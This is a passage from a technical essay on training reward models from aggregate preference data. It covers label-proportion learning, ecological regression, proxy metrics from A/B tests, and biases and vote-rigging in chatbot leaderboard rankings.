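The total variance of a corrected label is kp(1 − p), which is k times the variance of an ordinary label. In the example it is 2.5 instead of 0.25, so an average of corrected labels needs about ten times as many examples to be equally precise. Since each bag holds ten examples, one bag adds about as much precision to the average as one ordinary label.

Proving that a learning method can do this well took several years. The results use the regret, β, which is how much a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate model. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2023 guarantee as needing about k²/β² examples and reduces this to k/β² for squared error. If one of the candidates gives the true probabilities, k/β is enough. The paper also describes a problem of this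 easier kind for which every method needs at least about k/β examples. The table compares the results for bags of ten and a regret of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Labels and loss | Examples needed | With k = 10 and β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 1/β² | 10,000 |
| Bags, any bounded loss (2023) | k²/β² | 1,000,000 |
| Bags, squared error (2025) | k/β² | 100,000 |
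| Bags, squared error, true probabilities among the candidates (2025) | k/β | 1,000 |

With individual labels, the last case would need only about 100 examples, so the cost of using bags is again a factor of ten.

All these guarantees assume random bags that don't overlap. The 2025 proofs also assume a finite set of candidate models, although Busa-Fekete and colleagues expect standard techniques to extend them to infinite sets. The improvement comes from how their loss compares each bag with the average. It compares how far the bag's number of 1s is from average with how far the model's predicted number is from average. In a simple simulation, the variance of this loss stayed near 0.034 for bags of up to 128 examples, while the variance of two earlier unbiased losses grew in proportion to bag size.

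Squared error is not the usual loss for reward models. Applebaum and colleagues extend the k/β² result to a wide range of losses, including the log loss behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Applied to a reward model, their loss for one bag is

average of log(1 + e^d) − p × average of d − (s − p) × (sum of d in the bag − k × average of d)

where the averages are over the whole dataset. Only the last term uses the bag's own share. If first responses won unusually often in a bag, the loss falls when the model gives them an unusually large total lead there. The result requires d² to have a finite average. The faster k/β rate also requires a fixed limit on how large d can get, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have unless its developer imposes one.

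The methods work well on images. In one of the 2025 tests, a neural network learned to tell animals from machines in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Animals make up 60% of the pictures, so giving every picture the majority label would be right 60% of the time. With bags of 64 pictures, all five losses that Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared reached over 80% accuracy from fewer than 800 proportions. A reward model would learn less from the same number of bags, because votes on responses are much noisier than labels for these pictures, where people almost never disagree about whether they see an animal.

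In experiments by Applebaum and colleagues, plain proportion matching did best with small bags, and their unbiased loss usually did best with large ones. With random bags, proportion matching is biased unless the model can represent the true probabilities. Applebaum and colleagues attribute its weaker results to this bias growing with bag size. With bags of 2,048, no method learned anything useful from the four standard datasets they used.

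### When proportions determine individual labels

Getting the proportions right doesn't guarantee correct individual labels. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) treat the two problems separately in *On Learning from Label Proportions*. They first show that a model that matches the proportions in enough training bags will also predict the proportions in new bags well. The number of bags needed grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. For an error of 0.1 in the proportions, going from bags of 10 to bags of 1,000 raises their bound on the number of bags by at most 65%.

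Accurate shares guarantee accurate individual labels only under further conditions. One is that nearly all the examples in a bag have the same label. If at least a fraction 1 − η of them do, and the model's predicted share is within ε of the true one, then the model labels at least 1 − 2η − ε of the examples correctly. If the model gets the share exactly right, a bag with 95% wins for A guarantees that at least 90% of the labels are correct. With 60% wins the guarantee is only 20%, as it was under the Duncan–Davis bounds for a judge with the right win rate. If every bag is split exactly in half, a model can match every share and get every label wrong.

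Random sampling can also be enough, even when the bags are far from pure. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of examples, half in each direction. Its predicted share will typically miss the true one by about 14 percentage points in random bags of ten, but by only 1.4 points in bags of 1,000. The errors are easier to detect in small bags because they cancel less completely there. Yu and colleagues prove that if the examples in each bag are drawn independently from the same population, and the model predicts the right overall share for that population, then sufficiently accurate predicted bag shares imply accurate labels.

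Other methods use bags with different shares. They assume that examples with the same label have the same distribution of features in every bag, which is the label-shift assumption again. Brahmbhatt, Saket and Raghuveer (2023), in *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions*, trace this approach to a 2008 method by Quadrianto and colleagues. A small example shows how it works. First responses win 70% of comparisons in one bag and 30% in another. The first response is the only one to cite a source in 48% of comparisons in the first bag and 32% in the second. If q₁ is the rate of such comparisons among wins and q₀ is the rate among losses, then

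0.7q₁ + 0.3q₀ = 0.48

0.3q₁ + 0.7q₀ = 0.32

The solution is q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.2. So if only the first response cites a source in a comparison from the first bag, that comparison is a win with probability 0.42/0.48, or about 88%. The difference q₁ − q₀ is the gap between the two feature rates divided by the gap between the two shares. This division multiplies any error in the gap between the feature rates by 2.5 when the shares are 70% and 30%, and by 25 when they are 52% and 48%.

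In *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise*, Zhang, Wang and Scott (2022) build on a related method that works with pairs of bags. It assigns the label 1 to every item in the bag with the higher share of positives and 0 to every item in the other. If two equally large bags have shares of 70% and 30%, these labels are wrong 30% of the time. Because the error rates are known, training can allow for them. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to more than two classes and prove an upper bound on the model's error, which loosens as the labels get noisier. They criticise proportion matching for having little theoretical basis and failing in some natural settings.

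Real groups rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, but learning sometimes works anyway. Yu and colleagues used census records for about 32,600 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated each occupation, or each racial group, as one bag. For comparison, they gave each person their group's majority label, much like copying a win rate.

| Grouping | Bags | Error when learning from proportions | Error when copying the group's majority |
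|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| Education | 16 | 19.6% | 22.3% |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Family relationship | 5 | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Race | 5 | 24.0% | 24.3% |

Five bags of people grouped by family relationship worked about as well as the 41 based on native country, but five bags grouped by race were almost useless. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of people's features across the racial groups, which made most of the bags redundant. The good results also depended on the method's assumption that a linear rule could separate high from low earners by a wide margin, since five proportions alone could not have determined the weights of the 123 features it used.

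*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the bags to depend on the features, as in the census example. In its experiments, methods designed for random bags did less well on such bags. Instead of random bags, the paper assumes that each label depends only on the features of its own example, not on the rest of the bag. The true probabilities then still minimise the proportion-matching loss, although other probabilities may too.

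Ma and colleagues also use the variation in the counts to narrow the choice. Ten prompts with a 50% chance each produce five wins on average, with a variance of 2.5. Five prompts at 90% and five at 10% also produce five wins on average, but with a variance of 0.9. Over many similar bags, a model can use this difference to learn how far apart its predictions should be. The variance doesn't show which prompts should get the high predictions, and Ma and colleagues don't prove that their method always finds the true probabilities.

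Even when the proportions contain enough information, extracting it may take too much computing time. With individual labels, a computer can quickly find a linear rule that fits the data if one exists. Brahmbhatt and colleagues report earlier proofs by Saket that the same task is NP-hard with bags, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. For bags of up to ten examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that fits even slightly more than a tenth of the bags. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions*, Fish and Reyzin (2020) prove hardness for other simple kinds of rule, but their setting has only one bag, and the aim is to predict the proportion, not the individual labels.

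These proofs concern worst-case data. Brahmbhatt and colleagues give a fast method for learning linear rules when the features are normally distributed and the examples are independent given their labels. If every bag is half positive and half negative, the method can't distinguish the right rule from its opposite. The successful experiments with images also suggest that hardness is a smaller obstacle in practice than noise or unsuitable bags.

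### Pooled votes and system pairs

The theory for random bags could fit some preference data well. Suppose a company asks users to choose between two responses and wants to keep each vote private. A trusted server could randomly divide the comparisons into groups of ten and report to the developers only how many times the first response won in each group. This would protect the votes but not the conversations, because the developers would still see every prompt and response. Training a reward model as good as one trained on individual votes would also take about ten times as many comparisons.

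If the order of the responses is random, p is 0.5, but the bags are still useful. The shares in random groups of ten vary by about 16 percentage points by chance, and the model learns from that variation. It would be unable to tell good responses from bad ones only if every bag were split exactly five to five.

Pooling alone doesn't guarantee privacy either. If the first response won all ten comparisons in a group, the average reveals every vote. In *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the published averages. One vote changes the share in a group of k by at most 1/k, so larger groups need less noise. For linear regression with proportion matching, they also recommend grouping examples with similar features, because the groups then differ more from one another. But the derivation of the corrected label would not hold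 for such groups, so whoever pools the votes has to tell the developers how the groups were formed.

Two searches of arXiv found no work that trains a preference or reward model from bags of comparisons, although such work may exist elsewhere or under another name. The closest result was *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), which combines several people's ratings of the same pair of responses. With an 11-point scale, its best method needed about 36% fewer raters than a regularised average. Because those ratings all describe one comparison, the method doesn't have to work out which comparison in a group earned which label. Predictions of how well reward models would learn from pooled votes therefore rest on theory and on experiments with other kinds of data.

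A leaderboard's win rates are also proportions, but each one comes from comparisons between the same two systems, so one step of the derivation fails. The correction subtracts (k − 1)p because the other examples in a random bag are typical of the whole population. In a bag of comparisons between systems A and B, the other examples instead contribute (k − 1) times A's win rate against B.

The resulting error is enormous in large bags. Suppose the first-listed system wins half of all comparisons on a leaderboard, and system A, listed first, beats system B on 600 of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt's corrected label would be 600 − 999 × 0.5 = 100.5, when the labels should average 0.6. Using A's own win rate as p removes the error, but every prompt then gets the same soft label, 600 − 999 × 0.6 = 0.6, which adds no information beyond the win rate.

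Proportion matching doesn't depend on that step. People's votes on a pair of responses presumably don't depend on which other comparisons are in the bag, so Ma and colleagues' assumption is reasonable if the features include the full text. The true preference probabilities would then match the win rate, apart from chance. But a reward model that detects A's style and scores all of A's responses 0.41 points above B's would match it too. Win rates from many pairs of systems would rule out some such shortcuts, but even nine systems give only 36 win rates.

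A leaderboard that can't release individual votes could make its data much more useful by splitting each system pair's comparisons into small random groups. For A and B, it could publish A's win share in each of 100 groups of ten prompts, instead of one share for all 1,000. The grouping within this pair would be random, so the corrected label 10s − 9 × 0.6 would be valid. The 100 shares would provide about as much information as 100 individual votes. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the earlier one, where A won 90% of coding prompts and 30% of chat prompts, but not a difference of ten points.

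## Inferring what makes a response good from differences between systems

Systems on a leaderboard differ in writing style as well as win rate. If systems that cite sources more often also win more often, a developer might conclude that people like sources, and reward every response that cites one. This would turn win rates into a reward for single responses without any individual votes. The sociologist Leo Goodman described this method, called ecological regression, in 1953, three years after Robinson's paper.

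### Goodman's regression

Suppose several systems answer the same prompts against a common rival. Let x be the share of a system's responses that cite a source. The system's win rate is then

W = x c + (1 − x) u

where c is the win rate of its responses with a source and u is the win rate of those without. The equation holds exactly, since every response either cites a source or doesn't. The developer knows W and x for each system but not c or u.

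Goodman's regression assumes that c and u are the same in every system, or at least that their variation is unrelated to x. A plot of W against x then follows a straight line, apart from noise. The line's height estimates u at x = 0 and c at x = 1, and its slope estimates the difference a source makes. Suppose three systems cite sources in 20%, 40% and 60% of their responses and win 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The line is W = 0.3 + 0.5x, so responses without a source should win 30% of the time and those with one should win 80%.

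Other explanations fit the same win rates equally well. Each cell in the table gives the win rate with a source, then without.

| | System citing in 20% | System citing in 40% | System citing in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources help | 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% |
| Sources make no difference | 40%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 60% |
| Sources hurt | 32%, 42% | 44%, 54% | 56%, 66% |

If citing sources makes no difference, the systems that cite more write better responses both with and without sources. If citing sources hurts, a response from any system loses ten points by citing one, but the better systems still cite more. The win rates lie on the same straight line in all three cases, so a good fit is not evidence for Goodman's assumption.

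In social science, a contextual effect occurs when members of one group behave differently depending on who else lives in their area. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* gives an example from the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. Wallace got more votes in North Carolina counties with more Black residents, so Goodman's regression suggests that Black voters were his strongest supporters. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they chose him. White voters supported him more in counties with more Black residents.

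Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, give the exact size of the error:

regression slope − true difference = δ_W / Var(x)

Here δ_W measures whether responses of the same kind win more often when they come from systems with a higher x. It is the covariance between winning and x, calculated separately for responses with and without a source and then averaged. Suppose having a source doesn't affect whether a response wins, and the three systems write equally many responses. Overall, responses with a source win 53.3% of the time and those without win 47.8%. The true difference is 5.6 points and the slope is 50, so the error is 44.4 points.

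Even the correct figure of 5.6 points would mislead a developer, since responses with sources win more often overall only because the better systems write more of them. Ecological inference aims to recover differences between individuals, but training a reward model also requires knowing whether the feature itself makes a response better.

### Longer answers from better systems

Suppose three systems differ in average length and quality, and within each system, quality falls by one point for every extra 100 words. Comparing the systems' averages can still suggest that longer responses are better.

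| System | Average length | Average quality | Quality of an answer with L words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 words | 4 | 6 − L/100 |
| Medium | 300 words | 5 | 8 − L/100 |
| Large | 400 words | 6 | 10 − L/100 |

This could happen if larger models included more useful information in their answers, while each model's longest answers rambled. A line through the three averages gives the reward 2 + L/100, which matches every system's average quality and so ranks the systems correctly.

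Suppose the medium system writes two answers to the same prompt, one of 250 words and one of 350. Their true qualities are 5.5 and 4.5, but the reward gives them 4.5 and 5.5. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, people prefer the shorter answer 73% of the time, but the reward implies 27%. The reward misranks any two answers from the same system that differ in length, so a developer who generates ten answers with that system and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep the worst.

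Individual labels don't automatically solve the problem. If the developer had a quality rating for every answer and fitted one line to all of them, the slope per 100 words would be

(6,667 − s²) / (6,667 + s²)

where 6,667 is the variance of the three average lengths and s is the standard deviation of length within each system. With s = 50 the slope is +0.45, and with s = 150 it is −0.54. The sign changes at about 82 words. As in Robinson's census data, the result depends on how much of the variation lies between groups.

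Comparing answers from the same system removes this problem, but differences between prompts can still cause a similar one. Hard questions may get answers that are both longer and worse, in which case shortening the answers wouldn't help. Comparing one system's answers to the same prompt removes that problem too.

### King's model and its critics

Goodman's regression can also give impossible answers. In part of a Wisconsin congressional district in 2020, it implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House of Representatives. The political scientist Gary King addressed this problem in his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* by combining the regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds.

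In the example with sources, King's model would treat each system's c and u as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. Each system's totals further restrict its pair. For the system that cites in 60% of its responses and wins 60% of the time, c must be at least 33%, and each possible value of c goes with exactly one value of u. The model uses the results for all the systems to estimate which of these pairs is most plausible. It therefore gives a possible pair of values for each system, whereas Goodman's regression gives only one overall pair.

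However, the distribution is the same whatever a group's composition. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* explains that Goodman made the same assumption, so the basic model does not account for contextual effects. The paper credits two earlier critics, Rivers and Lewis, with this point. Lewis accepted that when its assumptions hold, the model gives more precise estimates than ordinary regression and also provides estimates for each area, but he considered it a solution only in that sense.

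King's book discusses controlling for other characteristics of an area, but researchers often haven't done so. One reason is that ecological inference is common in US voting rights cases, and court rulings in the late 1980s focused on whether racial groups vote differently, regardless of the cause. A developer building a reward model can't ignore the cause of a difference.

Simulations in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) suggest that the controls matter much more than the choice between Goodman and King. The simulations used 1,000 datasets of 500 areas each, generated from King's distribution but with three background variables that affected both composition and behaviour. Adding controls reduced the typical error from 5.4 to 1.4 percentage points for Goodman's regression and from 5.1 to 1.6 for King's model.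 King's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 22% of the time without controls and 74% with them.

### How little nine systems can settle

If the 36 win rates among nine systems follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they contain only eight independent numbers. Each system has one score, and only the differences between scores matter, so we can set one score to zero. The other eight determine all 36 win rates. As in the earlier example with three responses, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 77.8% of the time. Measuring that third win rate would test the formula but wouldn't add another number to fit.

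Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as length and the number of headings, and a system's score is the average reward of its responses. This is an approximation, because a win rate also depends on how much the rewards vary. Eight scores can determine at most eight weights. With the 11 formatting features that Curci and colleagues used to tell models apart, at least three weights would remain undetermined, and reward models typically use thousands of features.

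The free weights can greatly change the rewards of single responses. If all nine systems joke in 5% of their responses, the reward for a joke could be plus ten points or minus ten without changing any system's relative score. Training would still give jokes some reward, but that reward would come from the model's starting point and the training method, not from the votes.

Real win rates don't follow the formula exactly, and the deviations could add information, up to the full 36 numbers. More systems would also add information, and the 52 in Moondra and colleagues' data would give 51 independent scores. With nine systems, splitting the prompts into ten types would give 80 scores instead of eight, although each would be less precise. But more scores don't remove a contextual effect. If another 300 systems followed the same pattern as the three in the length example, the slope would be just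 as wrong and would look much more certain.

### Controlling for differences between systems

A developer could instead compare systems that are alike in other ways, such as size and release date. McCartan and Kuriwaki's main condition for this to work, called coarsening at random, is that among groups with the same background characteristics, the average outcome for each kind of member is unrelated to the group's composition or size. For instance, among systems of the same size and age, those that cite more sources must not write better responses for some other reason.

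They also require positivity, meaning that composition must still vary enough among otherwise similar groups. Suppose model size explains all the differences in quality between systems in the length example. Comparing models of the same size would then give the correct slope of −1, but only if some of them wrote longer answers than others. The three systems in the example all differ in size, so this comparison is impossible.

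The two conditions often conflict. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* considers controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 when analyzing the 1968 election results. Comparing counties with similar histories would be more convincing, but that history predicts the share of Black voters so well that little variation in that share would remain.

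If both conditions hold, the win rate still has a simple form:

W = x c(z) + (1 − x) u(z), on average

where z stands for the background characteristics. The developer fits this equation and predicts what each system's win rate would be if all its responses cited a source. Averaging these predictions, weighted by how many responses with a source each system actually wrote, gives the estimate for such responses. The same steps with x = 0 give the estimate for responses without one. Because the effect of a source may depend on z, the regression has to multiply z by x, not just add it as a separate term.

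McCartan and Kuriwaki tested their version of this method on voter registration in 1,759 precincts around Miami, where public records show each voter's race and party. Simple regression overestimated the Republican share among White and Hispanic voters by nine percentage points each, and gave negative shares for Black and Asian voters. With 16 background variables and indicators for local areas, the errors fell to 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. One variable was the share of Hispanic residents who are of Cuban origin, which mattered because Cuban Americans are more often Republican than other Hispanic voters.

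Controls helped less in two other tests with known answers. In North Carolina, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's model estimated the gap at 72 points, and adding controls with the newer method removed only about six points of the error. In 63 congressional districts, every method tended to underestimate how many people voted for different parties for president and for the House. People did this least in precincts where their own party dominated. Because the behaviour was related to the precinct's composition, controlling for composition left little variation to learn from.

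Leaderboards may well resemble the second case. A developer that trains a system carefully is likely to improve its accuracy, formatting and use of sources together, and public information about the training may not be enough to separate them. There are also far fewer systems than precincts.

Since nobody can measure every relevant difference, McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a limit on how much a hidden one could matter:

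|error| ≤ ρ S C_γ C_α

C_γ² is the share of the unexplained variation in outcomes that the hidden factor would account for. C_α rises with the share of the variation in composition that the factor would account for. The correlation ρ is at most 1. S comes from the data, and in a simple regression without controls, it is the standard deviation of the win rates around the regression line divided by the standard deviation of x.

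Suppose these are 5 and 20 percentage points, so S is 0.25, and the slope is 0.30. The formula then gives a robustness value of 68%, so a hidden factor that accounts for less than 68% of the variation in both places can't explain away the whole slope. However, a system's general ability could plausibly account for more than that. In the length example, the three averages lie exactly on the line, so S is zero. The hidden differences between the systems also rise exactly in step with length, which makes C_α infinite, and the formula gives no limit.

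Researchers can judge how much a hidden factor might plausibly change a result by comparing it with the factors they have measured. In the 1968 data, leaving out a county's state could change the estimated difference between racial groups by almost 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the North Carolina registration data, leaving out any one control changed the result by less than 0.10. An unmeasured factor of similar strength could therefore overturn the first result but not the second.

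### Ranges from weaker assumptions

The developer can also settle for a range. For the three systems that cite sources, the Duncan–Davis bounds put the overall difference between responses with and without a source between −56 and +83 points. Elzayn and colleagues narrow such ranges using only the signs of two associations. If responses with a source do at least as well as others from the same system, the difference is at least 5.6 points. If responses of the same kind (with or without a source) do at least as well in systems that cite more, the difference is at most Goodman's slope of 50 points.

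The developer only needs to assume that the two associations point in the same direction, and can then infer that direction from the win rates. Here the slope of 50 is above 5.6, so neither association can be negative, and the range is again 5.6 to 50 points.

Elzayn and colleagues applied this method to Covid-19 vaccination in US counties. They expected local rules and social norms to reinforce any difference between the parties, and about a million individual health records supported that expectation. They estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. Their range for the difference excluded zero and was 67% narrower than the Duncan–Davis range.

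The developer of a reward model wants to know whether a source improves a response from a given system, and the assumption comes close to presupposing the answer. If sources make responses worse, as in the last row of the earlier table, the overall difference is −3.3 points, well outside the range of 5.6 to 50. The length example also violates the assumption.

*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* instead lets c and u change with composition along straight lines, c = c₀ + c₁x and u = u₀ + u₁x. Substituting these into the equation for the win rate gives

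W = u₀ + (c₀ − u₀ + u₁)x + (c₁ − u₁)x²

A regression can estimate the three coefficients of this curve, but there are four unknowns. The method limits the remaining one by requiring every win rate to lie between 0 and 1. If W = 0.3 + 0.5x for every x from 0 to 1, u₁ must lie between −0.2 and 0.7. Within any system, a source could then change a response's win rate by anything from −20 to +70 percentage points, so even the sign of its effect is unknown.

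The good results given earlier come from only the 181 of 459 datasets that passed two checks. A dataset fails the first check if the regression's range is empty or doesn't overlap the Duncan–Davis range, and it fails the second if the Duncan–Davis range is 70 points wide or more. The example with three systems would fail the second check, because the win rate of responses with a source could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

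A leaderboard might publish each system's average use of several features, but not how often they occur together. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) studies this harder case using school exams in Rhode Island. The data included each county's pass rate and its shares of white students, poorer students and students learning English. For students who were neither poor nor learning English, the gap in mathematics pass rates between white and other students could be anywhere from −97 to +90 points. This range barely narrowed under the assumption that poorer students did no better than otherwise similar students.

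Moon argues that without further assumptions, such data can never determine the sign of a difference, because every kind of student in a county might have the same pass rate. This is true of differences within a county, but not always of differences across the whole population. If one system always cites sources and another never does, their win rates show exactly how often each kind of response wins, though not whether the sources are the reason.

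However, aggregate data can sometimes rule out an assumption. When Moon assumed that students with the same characteristics had the same pass rate in every county, no set of individual results could match the totals. Moon's assumption is the strict form of Goodman's, so a developer could run the same test on a leaderboard before trusting a regression.

### What randomised experiments add

A developer can avoid comparing different systems by changing one system and randomly assigning users to the old or new version. Suppose half the users of the medium system in the length example get answers that are 50 words longer but otherwise similar. Average quality falls from 5 to 4.5, which correctly shows that the extra words do harm. The medium system's general ability cancels out because both groups use it, and random assignment balances differences between users.

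Companies run many such A/B tests, but the outcome they care about most, such as whether people still use a product months later, is slow to measure and noisy. So they look for a proxy metric, a quicker measure that predicts the effect on the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, built one from 307 past tests of a large recommendation system. They used each test's estimated effects on the long-term outcome and on three short-term measures to estimate how the true effects vary together. They then chose the weighted average of the three measures that should best track the long-term effect in a new test.

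Correlating the estimated short-term and long-term effects would be misleading, because both are measured on the same users. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic people, its short-term and long-term results will both look better. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the errors in the two estimates often had a correlation of about 0.6. In an artificial example, they set the correlation between true effects to 0.2 and the correlation between errors to 0.7, with the errors having twice the variance of the true effects. The estimated effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 0.53. With more tests of the same size, the measured correlation would settle near 0.53 rather than 0.2.

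The size of the noise can be estimated within each test, so Tripuraneni and colleagues fitted a model that separates it from the variation in true effects. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that this separation can succeed even if every test is noisy, provided there are enough tests. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) tries to use the noise itself, treating correlated sampling error as "rank-informative" (a term from its subtitle) for choosing between proxies.

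The best proxy also depends on the size of the new test. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = (correlation between true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Suppose one measure has a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-term outcome but a noise ratio of 8, and another has a correlation of 0.4 and a noise ratio of 0.5. Their qualities are 0.27 and 0.33, so the second is better. In a test with 16 times as many users, the noise ratios are 16 times smaller and the qualities become 0.65 and 0.39, so the first is better.

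The table compares proxies on tests that Tripuraneni and colleagues had set aside. The proxy score is the number of tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which both changed significantly in opposite directions, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

| Proxy | Tests with a significant effect on the proxy | Proxy score | Quality |
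|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted average | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average from an earlier method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First short-term measure | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second short-term measure | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third short-term measure | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The new proxy is the best overall, but its quality of 0.30 is low. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as Tripuraneni and colleagues found they roughly are, the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign in about 60% of tests (1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π). The proxy should be more reliable when its own effect is large.

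### Why a proxy can fail on a new kind of change

Each A/B test measures the effect of one change, but learning a proxy from many tests means comparing different changes. This has the same problem as Goodman's regression, with tests in place of systems. A change can affect the long-term outcome in ways the proxy doesn't capture, and those effects may be related to its effect on the proxy.

Suppose that every extra 100 words still lowers quality by one point, but that developers have only ever lengthened answers by adding useful content, which raises quality by two points per 100 words. Every past test then shows a net gain of one point per 100 words, and length is a perfect proxy for quality. If a new version adds 100 words of padding instead, the proxy predicts a gain of one point, but quality falls by one. The past tests measured their effects correctly but didn't include a change that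 added words without content.

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects in a new test come from the same distribution as those in past tests. They found no significant evidence against this in their data, but they call the assumption strong and warn that the method may not suit settings that change a lot. The assumption is most plausible when a company keeps making the same sorts of change to the same product. Training a language model to raise the proxy is much riskier, because the model may find ways to raise it that no developer has tried.

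A proxy that reliably picks the better of two versions can also be a poor guide to single responses. Suppose the new version of an assistant adds a worked example to every answer, which makes its answers both longer and better. Length then correctly identifies the better version. But among the new version's answers to a given prompt, the longest may be the most repetitive, and the A/B test result would be the same either way.

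## Errors a reward model acquires from an aggregate

Correcting a judge's labels with a win rate can leave errors in place or add new ones, and a reward model trained on those labels learns both. A developer who compares only averages can easily miss these errors. They do the most harm when the developer selects or trains for the highest-scoring responses.

### Errors behind a matching total

Suppose people prefer A's answers to B's on 60% of coding prompts and 60% of chat prompts, while a judge prefers A's on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of chat prompts. With equal numbers of each type, the judge's errors cancel and its overall rate is also 60%, so a logit shift fitted to the overall rate would change nothing.

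A developer who used this judge to choose a system for each type of prompt would choose A for coding and B for chat. People would prefer the chosen answers on 60% of coding prompts but only 40% of chat prompts, or 50% overall. Using A for everything would give 60%. Training on the judge's labels has the same problem. A wrong reward on coding prompts changes how a system writes code, and an opposite error on chat prompts doesn't undo the change.

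Even when the totals differ, correcting the average may remove only a small part of the error. If e is the judge's error in points on each type of prompt, then

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e

Subtracting the average error from every score removes that average but leaves the variation around it. Suppose the judge overrates A by 30 points on coding and underrates it by 10 on chat. The average error is 10 points, and subtracting it leaves errors of +20 on coding and −20 on chat. The mean squared error falls from 500 to 400, but the chat error doubles in size.

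Collecting win rates for more pairs of systems doesn't always reveal how individual users rank them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations of users who rank six systems, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the systems in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second has ten equally large groups, each with its own ranking, and every group puts f fourth. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier system wins 60% of the time in all 15 pairs, so the Bradley–Terry formula ranks f last in both. But 40% of users in the first population like f best, and nobody in the second does. A judge that imitated the second population would match every win rate measured in the first, even though no user in the first has any of the second's ten rankings.

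### Votes that reward style

An aggregate can itself be a poor measure of what the developer cares about. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much style affects Arena's votes by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(left response wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γz)

Here β is a system's score, z measures the difference in style between the two responses, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Two responses of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) have a z of 0.02, while two of 20 and 40 tokens have a z of 0.33, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

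Length had a far larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. When the formula accounted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena later did the same for emojis and tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost even to very negative ones, possibly because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

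These estimates don't prove that style caused the votes. Li and colleagues point out that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove some real quality. Friendly answers may also be better in other ways.

Suppose, though, that A and B give equally good answers, and A wins 64% of votes only because its tone is more cheerful. A judge that ignores tone and gives A a 50% win rate is right about the quality of the answers. Correcting it to 64% adds 0.58 points to the score of every response by A, including those that are wrong and those that aren't cheerful. The correction is reasonable for predicting votes but a mistake if the developer wants accurate answers.

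### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

Some votes are dishonest. Arena's comparisons are anonymous, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that an attacker can identify which system wrote a reply with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were then enough to change the leaderboard. The researchers worked with Arena on defences, such as limits on how fast one person can vote, and estimate that these make an attack much more expensive.

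An attacker can raise a system's rank on Chatbot Arena by voting on comparisons that don't include it. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other systems can also change the target's score. This gives the attacker many more useful votes, because the target appears in only about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding hundreds of rigged ones improved a system's rank.

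A few honest votes can also decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. The runner-up had lost both, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

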